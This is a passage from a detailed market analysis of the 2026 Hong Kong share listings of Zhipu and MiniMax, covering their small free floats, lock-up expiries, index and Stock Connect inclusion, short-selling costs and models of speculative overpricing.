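During the exchange's consultation, some respondents raised this problem. They thought mainland companies would struggle to meet the test and might have to rely less on cornerstones. HKEX's own figures gave them some support. It applied the test to 62 mainland companies with no other listed shares that had joined its main market between 2020 and 2024. Only 27 would have passed, including eight of the 27 that joined in 2024. HKEX kept the test anyway, partly to encourage such companies to sell more new shares. Two investment firms thought the proposed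 levels were too low.

Those failures show that the test can be demanding for smaller companies. Supporters said the value condition spared large companies from selling more shares than they needed to. A fixed sum also makes some sense as a defence against manipulation, since anyone trying to buy the whole free float would need at least HK$600 million. But it does not ensure that there are enough shares to meet demand. A rising price can make a small float look large by value. At HK$821 in March, MiniMax's 17.1 million free shares were worth HK$14 billion, though investors had no more shares to trade than in January.

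### How 81% public can mean 5% free

MiniMax's public float was about 80.8% of its Class A shares. Nearly all of the rest belonged to Alibaba (about 39.7 million shares), which the exchange counts as connected, and MiniMax Matrix (5 million).

| MiniMax's Class A shares | Millions | % of Class A |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and MiniMax Matrix | 44.7 | 19.2 |
| Public but locked: cornerstones other than Alibaba | 15.1 | 6.5 |
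| Public but locked: other existing holders | 155.7 | 67.0 |
| Public and free to trade | 17.1 | 7.3 |
| **Total** | **232.5** | **100.0** |

The last three groups make up the public float of 80.8%, but only the 17.1 million free shares could trade. They were 7.3% of Class A shares. Including the 81.1 million unlisted Class B shares, they were 5.4% of the total, which HSBC rounded to 5%. The 80.8% counts shares held for employees as public. It also includes 5.4 million Class A shares set aside for three directors' options, without which the public float would be 78.5%.

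Once a company has listed, the exchange sets a minimum only for its public float. The rules in HKEX's *Ongoing Public Float Requirements* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, require a company to keep the percentage set at its listing, which is 10% for Zhipu and 12% for MiniMax. After 125 trading days, it can instead meet a minimum of 10% of the listed class, if those shares are worth at least HK$1 billion. A company must confirm every month that it complies, and both companies could do so throughout the first half of 2026 while more than 90% of their shares stayed locked or unlisted.

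## Who bought the small supply from January to June 2026

About 17 million shares of each company were free to trade, so modest purchases or sales could move both prices a long way.

### How a small float magnifies buying

The invented company again has 100 shares priced at HK$10, four of them free. Suppose the price must rise 1% to persuade owners to sell each additional 1% of the free shares. If a new investor buys one share, a quarter of the free float, the price rises 25% to HK$12.50 and the company's market value rises from HK$1,000 to HK$1,250. If 40 shares were free, the investor would spend a similar sum on one share, but the purchase would take only 2.5% of the float, raising the price to HK$10.25 and the market value by HK$25.

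The 1% rule is made up, and real owners may be much more or less willing to sell. When the float is small, one determined seller can also push the price down just as far. A small float therefore explains why the price moves so much, but not why it rises. A rise requires something else, such as good news or obstacles to short selling that keep pessimists out of the market.

In May 2026, Zhipu's share price rose 83.76% and its market value grew by almost HK$400 billion, on turnover of about HK$31 billion. The gain must be in Hong Kong dollars, because a gain of 400 billion yuan at that percentage would have taken the price well above HK$2,000, and the month's high was HK$1,993. The turnover is probably in Hong Kong dollars too, because the shares trade in that currency. If it were in yuan, it would still be only about HK$36 billion.

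The rise in Zhipu's value is less strange than it looks beside the HK$31 billion of turnover. About HK$380 billion of it came from applying the new price to 428 million shares that were locked or unlisted, while the free shares gained about HK$16 billion. The turnover was not all new money, because every purchase was also a sale. Even at HK$1,993 a share, HK$31 billion would have paid for 15.6 million shares, or 90% of Zhipu's free float, which suggests that investors were trading the same few shares repeatedly. News can also move a price with hardly any trading, whatever the size of the float, so the ratio of value to turnover doesn't show that scarcity caused the rise.

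### Prices from January to early July

| 2026 | Zhipu (HK$) | MiniMax (HK$) |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | 116.20 | 165 |
| First-day close, 8 and 9 January | 131.50 | about 345 |
| 18 March | – | 1,330 (day's high) |
| 29 May | 1,993 (day's high) | 840 |
| 5 June | 1,297 | about 552 |
| 8 June | 1,314 | 506 |
| 12 June | 1,097 | 396 |
| 22 June | about 2,400 (average of short sales) | about 590 (average of short sales) |
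| 2 July | 1,754 | 356.80 |
| 3 July | – | 346 |
| 7 July | 1,610 | – |

(Prices are closing prices unless marked.)

MiniMax peaked first, at HK$1,330, eight times its offer price. The financial news site 金融界 dates this high to 18 March in *纳入恒生科指之前最后一个交易日，港股大模型双雄智谱、MiniMax遭遇重挫* (2026). MiniMax was then worth over HK$410 billion, and for a time it was worth more than the search company Baidu, according to 钛媒体's *4100亿跌到1000亿，MiniMax怎么了？*. Zhipu's first peak came ten weeks later, when MiniMax had already lost over a third of its value.

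Both stocks then fell by about half in two weeks. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) reported that by 12 June Zhipu was 45% below its 29 May high and MiniMax was 53% below its 29 May close. The Hang Seng Tech Index fell only 8.4% in the month to 12 June, so a general decline in technology shares explains little of these falls.

Lee thought the approaching lock-up expiries were too simple an explanation on their own. A first expiry after six months is routine, and its effect depends on whether the owners have a strong reason to sell. Investors had also known the dates since January. Lee thought investors were reconsidering how much money and time the two companies would need to become profitable. Both had just announced plans to list in mainland China as well, where Zhipu hoped to raise 15 billion yuan.

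Zhipu's share price then more than doubled in ten days. Short sellers sold 178,900 of its shares for HK$430 million on 22 June, according to the news service 财联社 in *港股AI双雄遭空头伏击，7月迎超千亿港元解禁潮* (2026). The average price was about HK$2,400 a share, which values Zhipu at HK$1.07 trillion. 财联社 also said the price had approached HK$3,000, which would value the company at HK$1.3 trillion.

On 2 July, Zhipu's shares fell nearly 17% and MiniMax's nearly 15%. Analysts interviewed for Yicai's *千亿解禁压顶* (2026) gave several reasons besides the coming lock-up expiries. Reports that Meta planned to sell spare computing power had raised fears that the AI industry had built too much of it. Shares in large Chinese internet companies such as Tencent and Alibaba had also been recovering since 26 June, and a strategist at Everbright Securities International thought they were drawing money away from AI developers.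 Because only a small part of either company was available to trade, a fairly small withdrawal of money would have been enough to cause falls this large.

### What index funds had to buy

The Hang Seng Tech Index has 30 members. Tracker funds hold these companies in the same proportions as the index, so when a company joins, the funds have to buy its shares whatever the price.

On 22 May Hang Seng Indexes, which compiles the index, announced that Zhipu and MiniMax would replace the software companies Kingdee and Kingsoft from 8 June (The Standard, *Hang Seng Index constituents to increase by three*). The announcement came after trading had closed, and by then Zhipu had risen 26.93% that day and MiniMax 15.91%. *智谱、Minimax双双纳入恒生科技指数* (经济参考报, 2026) nevertheless presents these gains as the market's response to the announcement. India Infoline (2026) attributed the rally to reports that both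 companies were strong contenders, which means investors were buying before the funds did. Without that day's rise, Zhipu's gain for May would have been 45%.

Locked shares help a company qualify for an index but add little to its weight. Hang Seng Indexes' *Index Methodology General Guide* (2022) describes three ways of ranking candidates by size. Two use market value with locked shares included, and the third averages such a ranking with one adjusted for free float. If scarcity raises the price of a few free shares, it also raises the value of all the locked ones and so improves the company's rank.

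A company's weight in the index is calculated differently. Hang Seng Indexes' *Index Methodology* for a related index multiplies the share price by the number of issued shares and a free-float factor, which reduces the total to the part investors can buy. It also caps the weight of the largest members.

*Hong Kong tech gauge welcomes MiniMax, Zhipu in AI milestone amid slump* (Wu, 2026) reports that the weights on 8 June were 0.53% for Zhipu and 0.36% for MiniMax. These percentages show that the compiler left out most of the locked shares. Zhipu's 222 million H shares were worth HK$288 billion at the 5 June close. If that were 0.53% of the index, the index would be worth HK$54 trillion, while Tencent, one of its largest members, was worth HK$3.9 trillion. Counting only Zhipu's 17.35 million free shares gives a more believable HK$4.2 trillion. The same calculation for MiniMax gives HK$2.6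 trillion, so the compiler must have used somewhat different prices or share counts. Even so, neither weight fits a method that counted locked shares in full.

Morgan Stanley had estimated in April that the two companies could eventually make up 5% to 7% of the index, which would require tracker funds to buy US$1.25 billion to US$1.75 billion of their shares. These figures imply that the trackers managed about US$25 billion. JPMorgan expected a weight close to 9% and purchases of about US$4 billion, which implies that they managed about US$44 billion.

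The purchases were much smaller at the actual starting weights. Trackers managing US$25 billion to US$44 billion had to buy US$220 million to US$400 million of the two companies' shares. At the 5 June closing prices, that was 0.8 to 1.4 million Zhipu shares (5% to 8% of its free float) and 1.3 to 2.3 million MiniMax shares (7% to 13%).

The banks' larger forecasts could not have come true in June. All the free shares of both companies were worth about HK$32 billion on 5 June, so index funds would have had to buy almost all of them to reach JPMorgan's forecast of US$4 billion (HK$31 billion). Index weights that large were possible only after the lock-ups released many more shares, so the forecast buying would coincide with new supply. JPMorgan expected demand from index funds and mainland investors to absorb some of the selling after the expiries.

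Tracker funds usually trade at the last close before a change takes effect, in this case on 5 June. That day MiniMax fell by as much as 17% and Zhipu by more than 10%. The funds' required purchases were evidently too small to outweigh other investors' selling. Some of the sellers may have bought in May to sell to the funds.

### Stock Connect and mainland buyers

Southbound buying is the purchase of eligible Hong Kong shares by investors in mainland China through a trading link called Stock Connect. Zhipu became eligible on 8 June, the day it joined the index. The Shenzhen exchange added it and five other companies to its list that morning, as 张舟 reported in *盘中直线拉升！智谱大涨10%，港股通再次扩容* (2026). MiniMax was not on the list.

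The difference lies in MiniMax's Class B shares, whose extra votes bring it under special conditions. The Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hong Kong exchanges agreed to set these for companies with unequal voting rights, as the Shanghai Stock Exchange announced in *SSE, SZSE, HKEX Reach Consensus on Conditions for Bringing WVR Companies*. The version that took effect in October 2019, as set out by the Hong Kong financial news site Finet, requires that:

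- the company has been listed for six months and a further 20 Hong Kong trading days
- its average daily market value over the previous 183 days is at least HK$20 billion
- turnover in its shares over the same period is at least HK$6 billion
- the exchange has not publicly disciplined the company, or the holders of the extra votes, for breaking the rules that protect other shareholders.

MiniMax was large enough, but because it had listed on 9 January, it could not join on these terms before about 6 August, a month after its cornerstone investors' lock-up ended. Zhipu's shares carry one vote each, so it did not have to wait.

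Before 8 June, Bloomberg's analysts estimated that southbound investors from the mainland might buy HK$51 billion to HK$92 billion of Zhipu's shares and up to HK$47 billion of MiniMax's. At the 5 June close, Zhipu's free float was worth HK$22.5 billion, less than half the lower estimate.

The estimates probably came from applying a typical mainland stake to the whole company. Mainland investors often hold 11% to 20% of large Hong Kong technology companies, according to India Infoline. HK$51 billion and HK$92 billion are 11% and 20% of about HK$460 billion, Zhipu's market value at a share price of just over HK$1,030. But 11% of Zhipu is 49 million shares, and only 43 million would be free to trade even after the July release. Mainland investors could not buy a stake of the usual size until 2027 unless the company issued more shares.

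Actual southbound buying was smaller but still large relative to the float. Mainland investors bought over HK$5 billion more Zhipu shares than they sold in the two weeks after the stock became eligible, according to 财联社. That was roughly 2 to 4.5 million shares, or 12% to 26% of the free float, depending on when they bought. This resembles the example of the invented company, where one investor takes a quarter of the shares on sale.

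The timing suggests that mainland money did not drive Zhipu's share price. The shares rose to HK$1,993 in May, before Zhipu had joined Stock Connect or the index, so neither mainland investors using Stock Connect nor index-tracking funds can account for that rise. The buyers were investors with direct access to Hong Kong shares, and some of them were betting that mainland investors and tracker funds would buy later. In the first week of Stock Connect trading, the shares fell 15%, from HK$1,297 to HK$1,097. They rose only in the second week, when the company had important news.

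### The company news

In the first half of 2026, Zhipu repeatedly raised the usage-based prices it charges programmers and businesses that build on its models. The increases totalled more than 80%, while usage grew to several times its earlier level, 钛媒体 reported. Rising usage despite higher prices is good evidence of demand, especially when competitors are cutting their prices.

In mid-June, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open model that others can download and run, and raised its prices by at least another 30%. The model was strong at programming. The testing site Arena.AI ranked it second in the world at coding the visible parts of websites and apps, behind Claude Fable 5 from the American developer Anthropic, according to 张雅琦 in *智谱与MiniMax两级分化*. The US government had recently restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models, which drew investors' attention to Chinese alternatives.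 Zhipu's shares gained over 70% that week.

On social media, someone asked Elon Musk when a Chinese model would match Fable, and he suggested the first quarter of 2027. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, replied that it would not take that long. 财联社 listed this exchange among the causes of the rally, alongside the price increase and southbound buying. The exchange contained no information about Zhipu's sales, but with a float this small, a little enthusiasm could raise the share price a lot.

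MiniMax's shares closed 15% lower on 1 June, the day it launched its flagship model, M3. MiniMax said M3 scored 59% on a programming test, above OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it ninth among leading models. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, M3 ranked below fortieth. A week after the launch, MiniMax permanently halved M3's price.

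Goldman Sachs lowered its target price for MiniMax's shares by 14% because it expected the price cut to hurt profit margins. JPMorgan lowered its target from HK$1,100 to HK$400 and stopped recommending the shares, arguing that the lower price suggested the model was weaker than it had expected. Investors tended to value these companies as a multiple of their sales, so a price cut that lowered expected sales also lowered the valuation. In the consumer business, monthly users of Talkie and Xingye had fallen about 60% in the last quarter of 2025.

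Bank of America recommended both companies in June and expected MiniMax to catch up once the market had absorbed the released shares. Felix Wang of the research firm Hedgeye was the only analyst tracked by Bloomberg with the equivalent of a sell rating on Zhipu. He thought cheaper models from DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, threatened Zhipu's ability to charge more, and that new listings by other AI developers would compete for investors' money.

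张雅琦 reported from Bloomberg data that analysts' average forecast of Zhipu's sales had risen by almost 250% since the start of the year and overtaken the forecast for MiniMax. If investors had kept paying the same multiple of expected sales, an increase of 250% would have taken Zhipu's shares from HK$116.20 to about HK$407, which is a rough measure of how much the news could explain. By then the shares had risen more than 1,500%, to over HK$1,850.

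The remaining factor of about 4.5 is not all scarcity premium. The offer price may have been too low, and investors may have raised their expectations for the 2030s by more than analysts raised theirs for the next few years. But analysts' forecasts alone fall far short of justifying the price.

### Why the two prices parted

From the end of March to mid-June, Zhipu gained 170% and MiniMax lost about half its value. Traders profited by buying Zhipu and shorting MiniMax. Both companies had about the same small number of freely tradable shares, so the size of the float alone cannot explain why one price rose and the other fell.

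Company news fits the direction of the share price moves much better. MiniMax's shares fell on the day it launched a disappointing model, and Zhipu's rose sharply in the week it launched a good, higher-priced one. The small floats probably made both moves larger.

This test is imperfect because supply and demand for the two companies' shares also differed in other ways. HSBC estimated that about 65% of MiniMax's shares would be released in July, against 6% of Zhipu's. Investors who expected many more MiniMax shares to reach the market had reason to sell early, so part of its fall could have been the scarcity premium shrinking before the release. Zhipu also became available to mainland buyers on 8 June, at about the time MiniMax cut its price. MiniMax fell 8.4% that day and Zhipu rose 1.3%, and either event could explain the difference.

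MiniMax's long decline from March is harder to explain by supply alone, since the date of the July lock-up expiry was already public when the shares reached HK$1,330, before they fell to HK$396. An unnamed investor told 钛媒体 that the earlier price had contained too much "emotion and scarcity premium". Emotion and scarcity are difficult to separate, because enthusiasm makes buyers compete for a limited number of shares.

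The two share prices also moved together at times when the companies' news differed. Between 12 and 22 June, MiniMax rose by nearly half, although its most recent news was a price cut and a downgrade. 财联社 described MiniMax as following Zhipu upwards. They were the only two specialist Chinese AI developers in the Hang Seng Tech Index, so good news about one could raise investors' demand for both.

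## Why betting against the shares was expensive

In mid-May 2026, borrowing MiniMax shares cost about 39% of their value a year and borrowing Zhipu shares about 27%. The usual fee for heavily traded shares was 0.25%, according to figures from the data provider S3 Partners that Yu and Vishnoi reported. Tareck Horchani, who heads prime brokerage sales trading at Maybank Securities, called the fees "extremely expensive". The fees discouraged short sellers, the investors most likely to push the two prices down.

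### The steps of a short sale

Suppose a share trades at HK$100 and a short seller expects it to fall.

1. The short seller borrows one share from an owner, usually through a broker.
2. The short seller sells the share to another investor for HK$100.
3. The lender receives collateral worth slightly more than the share, say HK$105 in cash. The HK$100 from the sale covers most of it, so the short seller cannot spend that money on something else.
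4. While the loan lasts, the short seller pays the borrow fee. If the share price rises, the lender asks for more collateral.
5. To end the trade, the short seller buys a share in the market and returns it, and the lender gives back the collateral.

The fee is often taken out of the interest on the collateral. A lender who holds cash collateral earns interest on it and passes some back to the short seller as a rebate. *The Effects of Stock Lending on Security Prices* (Kaplan, Moskowitz and Sensoy, 2010) defines the loan fee as the market interest rate minus the rebate. If the interest rate is 3%, a fee of 0.25% leaves a rebate of 2.75%. A fee of 27% makes the rebate minus 24%, so the short seller gives up the 3% interest and also pays the lender 24% a year.

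Lenders can usually ask for their shares back at short notice. The short seller must then borrow from someone else or buy shares at once, whatever the price. The risk is greater when few owners have shares to lend.

### How lock-ups shrank the supply of loans

Owners of locked shares could hardly lend them, which left the owners of about 17 million free shares in each company as possible lenders. Many of them probably did not lend, since individuals who hold a few hundred shares seldom arrange it, though large institutions often lend routinely. In *Equity Lending Markets and Ownership Structure*, Saffi and Sturgess (2009) found that the lending market depends on how much of a company institutions own and how concentrated the ownership is.

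Zhipu's offering sold 7.5 million shares to the public. Institutions other than the cornerstones received at most 9.9 million, assuming they got all the over-allotment shares. Many of these shares had been resold by May, but the allocation suggests that the institutions most likely to lend shares to short sellers started with only about 2% of the company.

The same share can be lent more than once, because the investor who buys it from a short seller can lend it again. Total short positions can therefore exceed the number of shares first offered for loan, though each new loan still needs an owner willing to lend.

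### Short positions and warrants in May

Short positions at each company were below 4% of all outstanding shares, according to S&P Global data in Yu and Vishnoi's report. At Zhipu, 4% of outstanding shares is 17.8 million, slightly more than the entire free float. At MiniMax it is 12.5 million, or 73% of the free float. A figure below 4% could therefore reflect either little short selling or short sellers having borrowed a large part of the free float.

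Daily short sales can fall because short sellers have run out of shares to borrow, and they do not show how many earlier positions are still open, so a fall does not necessarily mean that investors have become less bearish. MiniMax's daily short sales fell from over 900,000 shares on 24 April, more than 5% of its free float, to under 200,000 on 28 April. GMT Eight's *Retreat of Short Sellers Opens Valuation Window for Hong Kong’s AI Leaders* (2026) interpreted this as a retreat of bearish sentiment.

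Investors who cannot borrow a share can sometimes bet on a fall through derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the share price. Yu and Vishnoi found few such bets available for either company. Since late April, banks including JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley had issued at least 26 call warrants on each company's shares. These let the holder buy shares at a fixed price, so they gain value when the share price rises. The banks had issued very few put warrants, which gain value when the share price falls.

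The shortage of puts probably had the same cause as the high borrow fees. A bank that sells a put loses money when the share falls, so it normally hedges by borrowing shares and selling them short. At these companies it would have had to pay the high borrow fee and pass the cost on to its customers. A bank that sells a call hedges by buying shares, which doesn't require borrowing any. Demand for calls could therefore add to buying in a small free float, while pessimists had no comparable way to add to selling.

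### A short sale from May to July

Profit or loss on these shorts depended far more on the share price than on the borrowing fee. Suppose a short seller sold HK$100 of each company's shares on 14 May and closed each position on the first day the cornerstone investors could sell. Yu and Vishnoi reported gains since the offerings of about 400% for MiniMax and 860% for Zhipu, which imply sale prices of roughly HK$825 and HK$1,116.

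| | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Price at the start | about HK$825 | about HK$1,116 |
| Closing date | 9 July | 8 July |
| Price at the end | about HK$300 | about HK$1,825 |
| Change in price | –64% | +64% |
| Gain or loss from the price, per HK$100 sold | +HK$64 | –HK$64 |
| Borrow fee | –HK$6.0 | –HK$4.1 |
| Result | +HK$58 | –HK$68 |

The final prices come from the market values in 鲍 and *解禁日“不跌反涨”近13%后，智谱折价配售315亿港元*, and from MiniMax's fall of about 17% on 9 July, which 财联社 reported. The fees are the annual rates applied to a constant HK$100 for 56 and 55 days. Lenders charge on the current value of the shares, so the MiniMax fee would have been somewhat lower and the Zhipu fee higher.

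The two price moves almost cancelled out, so an investor who shorted equal amounts of both would have lost about HK$10, nearly all of it in fees. Waiting until July for cheaper borrowing would have saved HK$6 on MiniMax but missed a gain of HK$64.

A short seller who sold HK$100 of Zhipu shares in May and held on until 8 July would have lost HK$68, but the loss would have been much larger in June. When the price neared HK$3,000 that month, the same shares would have cost about HK$269 to buy back. The short seller would have needed another HK$169 of collateral to keep the trade open, and anyone who could not find it would have had to close the trade near the top.

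财联社 attributed part of the June rise to a short squeeze, in which a rising price forces short sellers to buy shares back and their purchases push the price up further. A small float makes a squeeze more likely because the forced buyers compete for few shares. The explanation is plausible, but 财联社 gives figures only for new short sales, not for shares bought back.

### Why the optimists may set the price

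The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that a share can be overpriced when investors disagree and pessimists cannot easily sell short. Bart and Masse (1981), in *Divergence of Opinion and Risk*, summarise him as claiming that the price then reflects the expectations of "only the most optimistic minority" of possible investors.

Suppose 20 investors each want at most one of the invented company's four free shares, and they value a share at HK$1, HK$2 and so on up to HK$20. The average valuation is HK$10.50, but four buyers are enough to hold all the free shares, so the price can reach HK$17, the most that the fourth most optimistic investor will pay. The other 16 investors think that price is too high, but they have no shares to sell.

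If pessimists can borrow and sell three shares, the market needs seven buyers and the price falls to HK$14. If the cornerstones' six shares are released from the lock-up instead, it needs ten buyers and the price falls to HK$11. Short selling and the end of a lock-up both lower the price here by adding shares that must be sold to less optimistic investors. This happens only because investors disagree about the share's value. If all 20 valued it at HK$10.50, the extra shares would not change the price.

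Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia challenged this conclusion in 1987. As Kaplan and colleagues summarise their argument, sensible buyers know that pessimists are missing from the market and that the price may not yet reflect bad news. They therefore offer less, so shares need not be overpriced on average. The obstacles to shorting Zhipu and MiniMax were public knowledge by May 2026, so Miller's argument applies here only if some buyers failed to allow for them or hoped to sell to someone more optimistic.

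### How a small float can feed a bubble

*Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles*, a 2006 paper by Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, presents a model centred on investors' hope of selling to a more optimistic buyer. They wanted to explain why American internet shares lost nearly 70% of their value in 2000, as lock-ups were expiring across the industry. New internet companies typically had about 80% of their shares locked.

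The model has two groups of investors who see the same public information. Each group trusts a different part of it too much, so their opinions drift apart, and which group is more optimistic can change over time. Nobody can sell short. Investors dislike risk, so the more shares they have to hold, the larger the discount they want. Insiders, who hold the locked shares, judge the information correctly but cannot sell until a date that everyone knows.

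Call the optimists' valuation *A*, the pessimists' valuation *B*, and the discount at which one group would hold the entire float *d*. In the paper's notation *d* is *Q*/(*ητ*), where *Q* is the number of tradable shares, *η* is each group's capacity to bear risk and *τ* is the precision investors attach to their information. Doubling the float doubles *d*. There are then two possible prices:

- If *A* – *B* is greater than *d*, the optimists hold every share and the price is *A* – *d*.
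- Otherwise both groups hold shares and the price is (*A* + *B*)/2 – *d*/2.

If short selling were free, the second formula would always apply. The difference between the two is the overpricing that comes from shutting pessimists out. With invented valuations of HK$20 and HK$10, and a discount of HK$1 for the original float, the results are:

| Size of the float | Price without short selling | Price with free short selling | Overpricing |
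|---|---|---|---|
| Original | HK$19.00 | HK$14.50 | HK$4.50 |
| 2.5 times | HK$17.50 | HK$13.75 | HK$3.75 |
| 10 times | HK$10.00 | HK$10.00 | None |

Zhipu's July release increased its free float to 2.5 times its earlier size. If 49% of MiniMax's shares became tradable, as 鲍 estimated, its float would grow about tenfold. On these numbers, a release like Zhipu's would leave most of the overpricing in place, while one like MiniMax's would eliminate it. The real valuations and discounts are unknown, so the table illustrates the difference in scale and does not predict either company's share price.

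Hong and colleagues add a second source of overpricing, the chance to resell. Even when two groups of investors agree on what a share is worth, each may pay more than that because the other may later become more optimistic and buy the share from it. This chance to resell is worth less when the float is large, because one group must then become far more optimistic before it will hold all the shares.

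The third element is selling by insiders. Each group assumes that insiders share its opinion and will keep many of their shares when the lock-up ends. Insiders are usually less enthusiastic than the optimists, so they sell more than the optimists expected, and the price falls even though the date was known months in advance. If both groups start with the same beliefs, the probability of a fall on that date is between 50% and 75% in the model. Studies of American offerings found a fall in around 60% of cases, so a rise at a single company would not refute the model.

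The model also predicts that when the float grows, the price falls sharply, turnover drops and price swings shrink. In one calculation, Hong and colleagues assumed that 80% of the price before the expiry was a bubble, half of it from optimism and half from the chance to resell. Multiplying the float by 2.5 lowered the price by 30%, and multiplying it by four lowered the price by 76%. These falls depend on the assumed 80%, so they don't show how overpriced Zhipu or MiniMax was.

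Better evidence comes from mainland China between 1994 and 2000. Several dozen companies had A shares, which only domestic investors could own, and B shares, which only foreigners could trade. Both carried the same rights, but A shares cost 400% more on average and changed hands five times as often. Mei, Scheinkman and Xiong found that the premium was smaller at companies with more tradable A shares. The companies' prospects cannot explain the price gap, because both classes were claims on the same profits. But domestic savers may have had few other investments to choose from, which would raise A-share prices even without speculation about resale.

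### Reading the borrow fee

A high borrow fee may mean that many investors expect the shares to fall, or only that few owners are lending them. MiniMax's shares cost more to borrow than Zhipu's. Because the two free floats were about the same size, the likelier reason is stronger demand to short MiniMax, though its owners may have been less willing to lend.

The fee is also weak evidence of how far short sellers expected a price to fall. Someone who borrowed MiniMax shares from 14 May to 9 July needed the price to fall just over 6% to break even. Paying the fee therefore made sense for anyone who expected a somewhat larger drop, even if they did not think the company was worth only a third of its price.

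Shareholders could earn the fee by lending their shares, which gave buyers a reason to pay more for them. Hong and colleagues cite a model by Duffie, Garleanu and Pedersen in which a share's price includes expected lending income. If the high fees were going to last only until July, that income would have justified a premium of at most 6% for MiniMax and 4% for Zhipu. The premium was therefore a small part of prices that had risen to five and almost ten times the offer price.

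Kaplan and colleagues tested whether making shares easier to borrow lowers their price. They worked with a fund manager that owned over US$15 billion of shares and had never lent them. Among the shares with high borrow fees, they chose two thirds at random for lending and withheld the rest. The manager lent over US$580 million of shares in September 2008 and over US$250 million in a second round between June and September 2009. Borrow fees on the shares chosen for lending fell by two to three percentage points relative to fees on the withheld shares, but returns and volatility did not change.

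This is strong evidence against assuming that cheaper borrowing alone would bring prices down. It is weaker evidence about Zhipu and MiniMax, because the average fees in the experiment were 7.3% and 4.1%, far below theirs. The manager's lending at its daily maximum averaged under 2% of each company's market value. The same percentage of Zhipu's market value would have been around 40% of its free float. The July releases also let owners sell shares outright, which the experiment did not test.

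Other research is divided. Kaplan and colleagues describe a study by Cohen, Diether and Malloy in which prices responded to changes in demand for borrowed shares but not in supply. In Hong Kong, where the exchange decides which shares investors may short, Chang, Cheng and Yu found that prices fell about 5% in roughly the two weeks after shares became eligible. The announcements of eligibility had no significant effect, which is odd if investors understood that the shares were overpriced. *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* (Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis, 2006) found that shares on which analysts disagreed more had higher returns, the opposite of Miller's prediction.

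### Buying Zhipu and shorting MiniMax

By June some investors were shorting MiniMax and buying Zhipu at the same time. An investor who buys HK$100 of Zhipu and shorts HK$100 of MiniMax loses only the fee if both rise by the same percentage. The trade earns money when Zhipu does better than MiniMax, even if both rise. It also avoids the cost and risk of shorting Zhipu.

Leonid Mironov, a portfolio manager at Gavekal Capital, told Bloomberg that buying Zhipu and shorting MiniMax was very profitable, 张 reported. He thought Zhipu had better models and more lasting earning power, and was better at convincing investors that its customers would stay. From the end of March to mid-June, the trade would have made about HK$220 with HK$100 on each side, before a borrow fee of roughly HK$8 to HK$9 at the May rate.

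Buying Zhipu protected the trade when MiniMax rose. Between 12 and 22 June, shorting MiniMax alone would have lost nearly HK$50 for every HK$100 sold, judging by the average price of short sales on 22 June. Zhipu more than doubled in the same ten days, so the combined trade still made about HK$70.

Analysts expected the July lock-up expiry to help the trade further, because it would release a much larger percentage of MiniMax than of Zhipu. 鲍 estimated that 49% of MiniMax would be released, and HSBC estimated 65%. Even the lower estimate was about eight times Zhipu's percentage. Owners could sell or lend the released MiniMax shares, and more lending would lower the borrow fee and bring in short sellers who had found it too high.

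If enough investors sold MiniMax in advance, most of the fall would come before July. Bank of America forecast a recovery after the lock-up expired, which implied that shorting the shares would stop being profitable. Investors who waited until the shares were cheap to borrow would then be shorting just as the selling ended.

Felix Wang of Hedgeye acknowledged that shorting MiniMax was popular, but thought Zhipu and MiniMax faced similar long-term problems. If he was right, an investor who bought Zhipu to offset the risk of shorting MiniMax was also buying an overpriced company.

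The trade was much less profitable for investors who joined late. An investor who sold short at the average short-sale prices of 22 June, about HK$2,400 for Zhipu and HK$590 for MiniMax, and closed the positions on the two release days would have lost HK$24 on Zhipu and gained HK$49 on MiniMax. The fee would have reduced the HK$25 net gain by about HK$2.

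## Which shares were released in July and which stayed locked

Zhipu's July release was 25.68 million cornerstone shares, or 5.8% of the company. MiniMax's was far larger, with published estimates ranging from 107 million to about 200 million shares. The company's filings suggest about 190 million, or 60% of all its shares, and possibly another 15.5 million held for employees.

### The first day of sale

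The bans on selling counted the day of listing, and their last days were 7 July for Zhipu and 8 July for MiniMax. HSBC gave these dates, as did Chan (2026) in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*. Yicai gave 8 and 9 July, the first days on which holders could sell.

By the same count, Zhipu's 12-month bans end on 7 January 2027 and MiniMax's on 8 January. Because 8 January is a Friday, MiniMax holders who are still locked up cannot sell on the exchange until Monday 11 January.

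### Zhipu's schedule

| Holders of Zhipu shares | Shares (millions) | % of all shares | Source of the lock-up | First day of sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public and ordinary institutions | 17.35 | 3.9 | None | January or February 2026 |
| Cornerstone investors | 25.68 | 5.8 | Contract | 8 July 2026 |
| Earlier holders, H shares | 178.3 | 40.0 | Chinese company law | 8 January 2027 |
| Earlier holders, unlisted shares | 224.5 | 50.4 | Chinese company law | No date, because the shares are unlisted |
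| **Total** | **445.8** | **100** | | |

China's company law bans anyone who held shares before a public offering from transferring them for a year after the listing. Zhipu is incorporated in mainland China, so the law covers all its earlier investors, whether or not they signed a lock-up agreement. The ban is also harder to avoid than a contractual lock-up, which the parties can agree to end early.

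Yicai described the 40% due for release from January 2027 as belonging to employees and other holders. That percentage matches the 178.3 million H shares that earlier shareholders had converted from unlisted ones. Outside investors own most of these, so Yicai's description is misleading about who will be able to sell.

The legal ban on selling the unlisted half of the company's shares ends at the same time, but their owners cannot sell them on the Hong Kong market without first converting them into H shares and listing them.

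### MiniMax's schedule

| Holders of MiniMax shares | Shares (millions) | % of all shares | Source of the lock-up | First day of sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public and ordinary institutions | 17.1 | 5.4 | None | 9 January 2026 |
| Cornerstone investors | 16.5 | 5.3 | Contract | 9 July 2026 |
| miHoYo and IDG | 25.8 | 8.2 | Listing rules | 9 July 2026 |
| Alibaba's earlier stake | 38.2 | 12.2 | Contract | 9 July 2026 |
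| Other pre-IPO investors | 109.1 | 34.8 | Contract | 9 July 2026 |
| Employee shares, except those for directors' options | 15.5 | 4.9 | Probably contract | Probably 9 July 2026 |
| Shares for three directors' options | 5.4 | 1.7 | Listing rules | 11 January 2027 |
| Founders | 86.1 | 27.5 | Listing rules | 11 January 2027 |
| **Total** | **313.6** | **100** | | |

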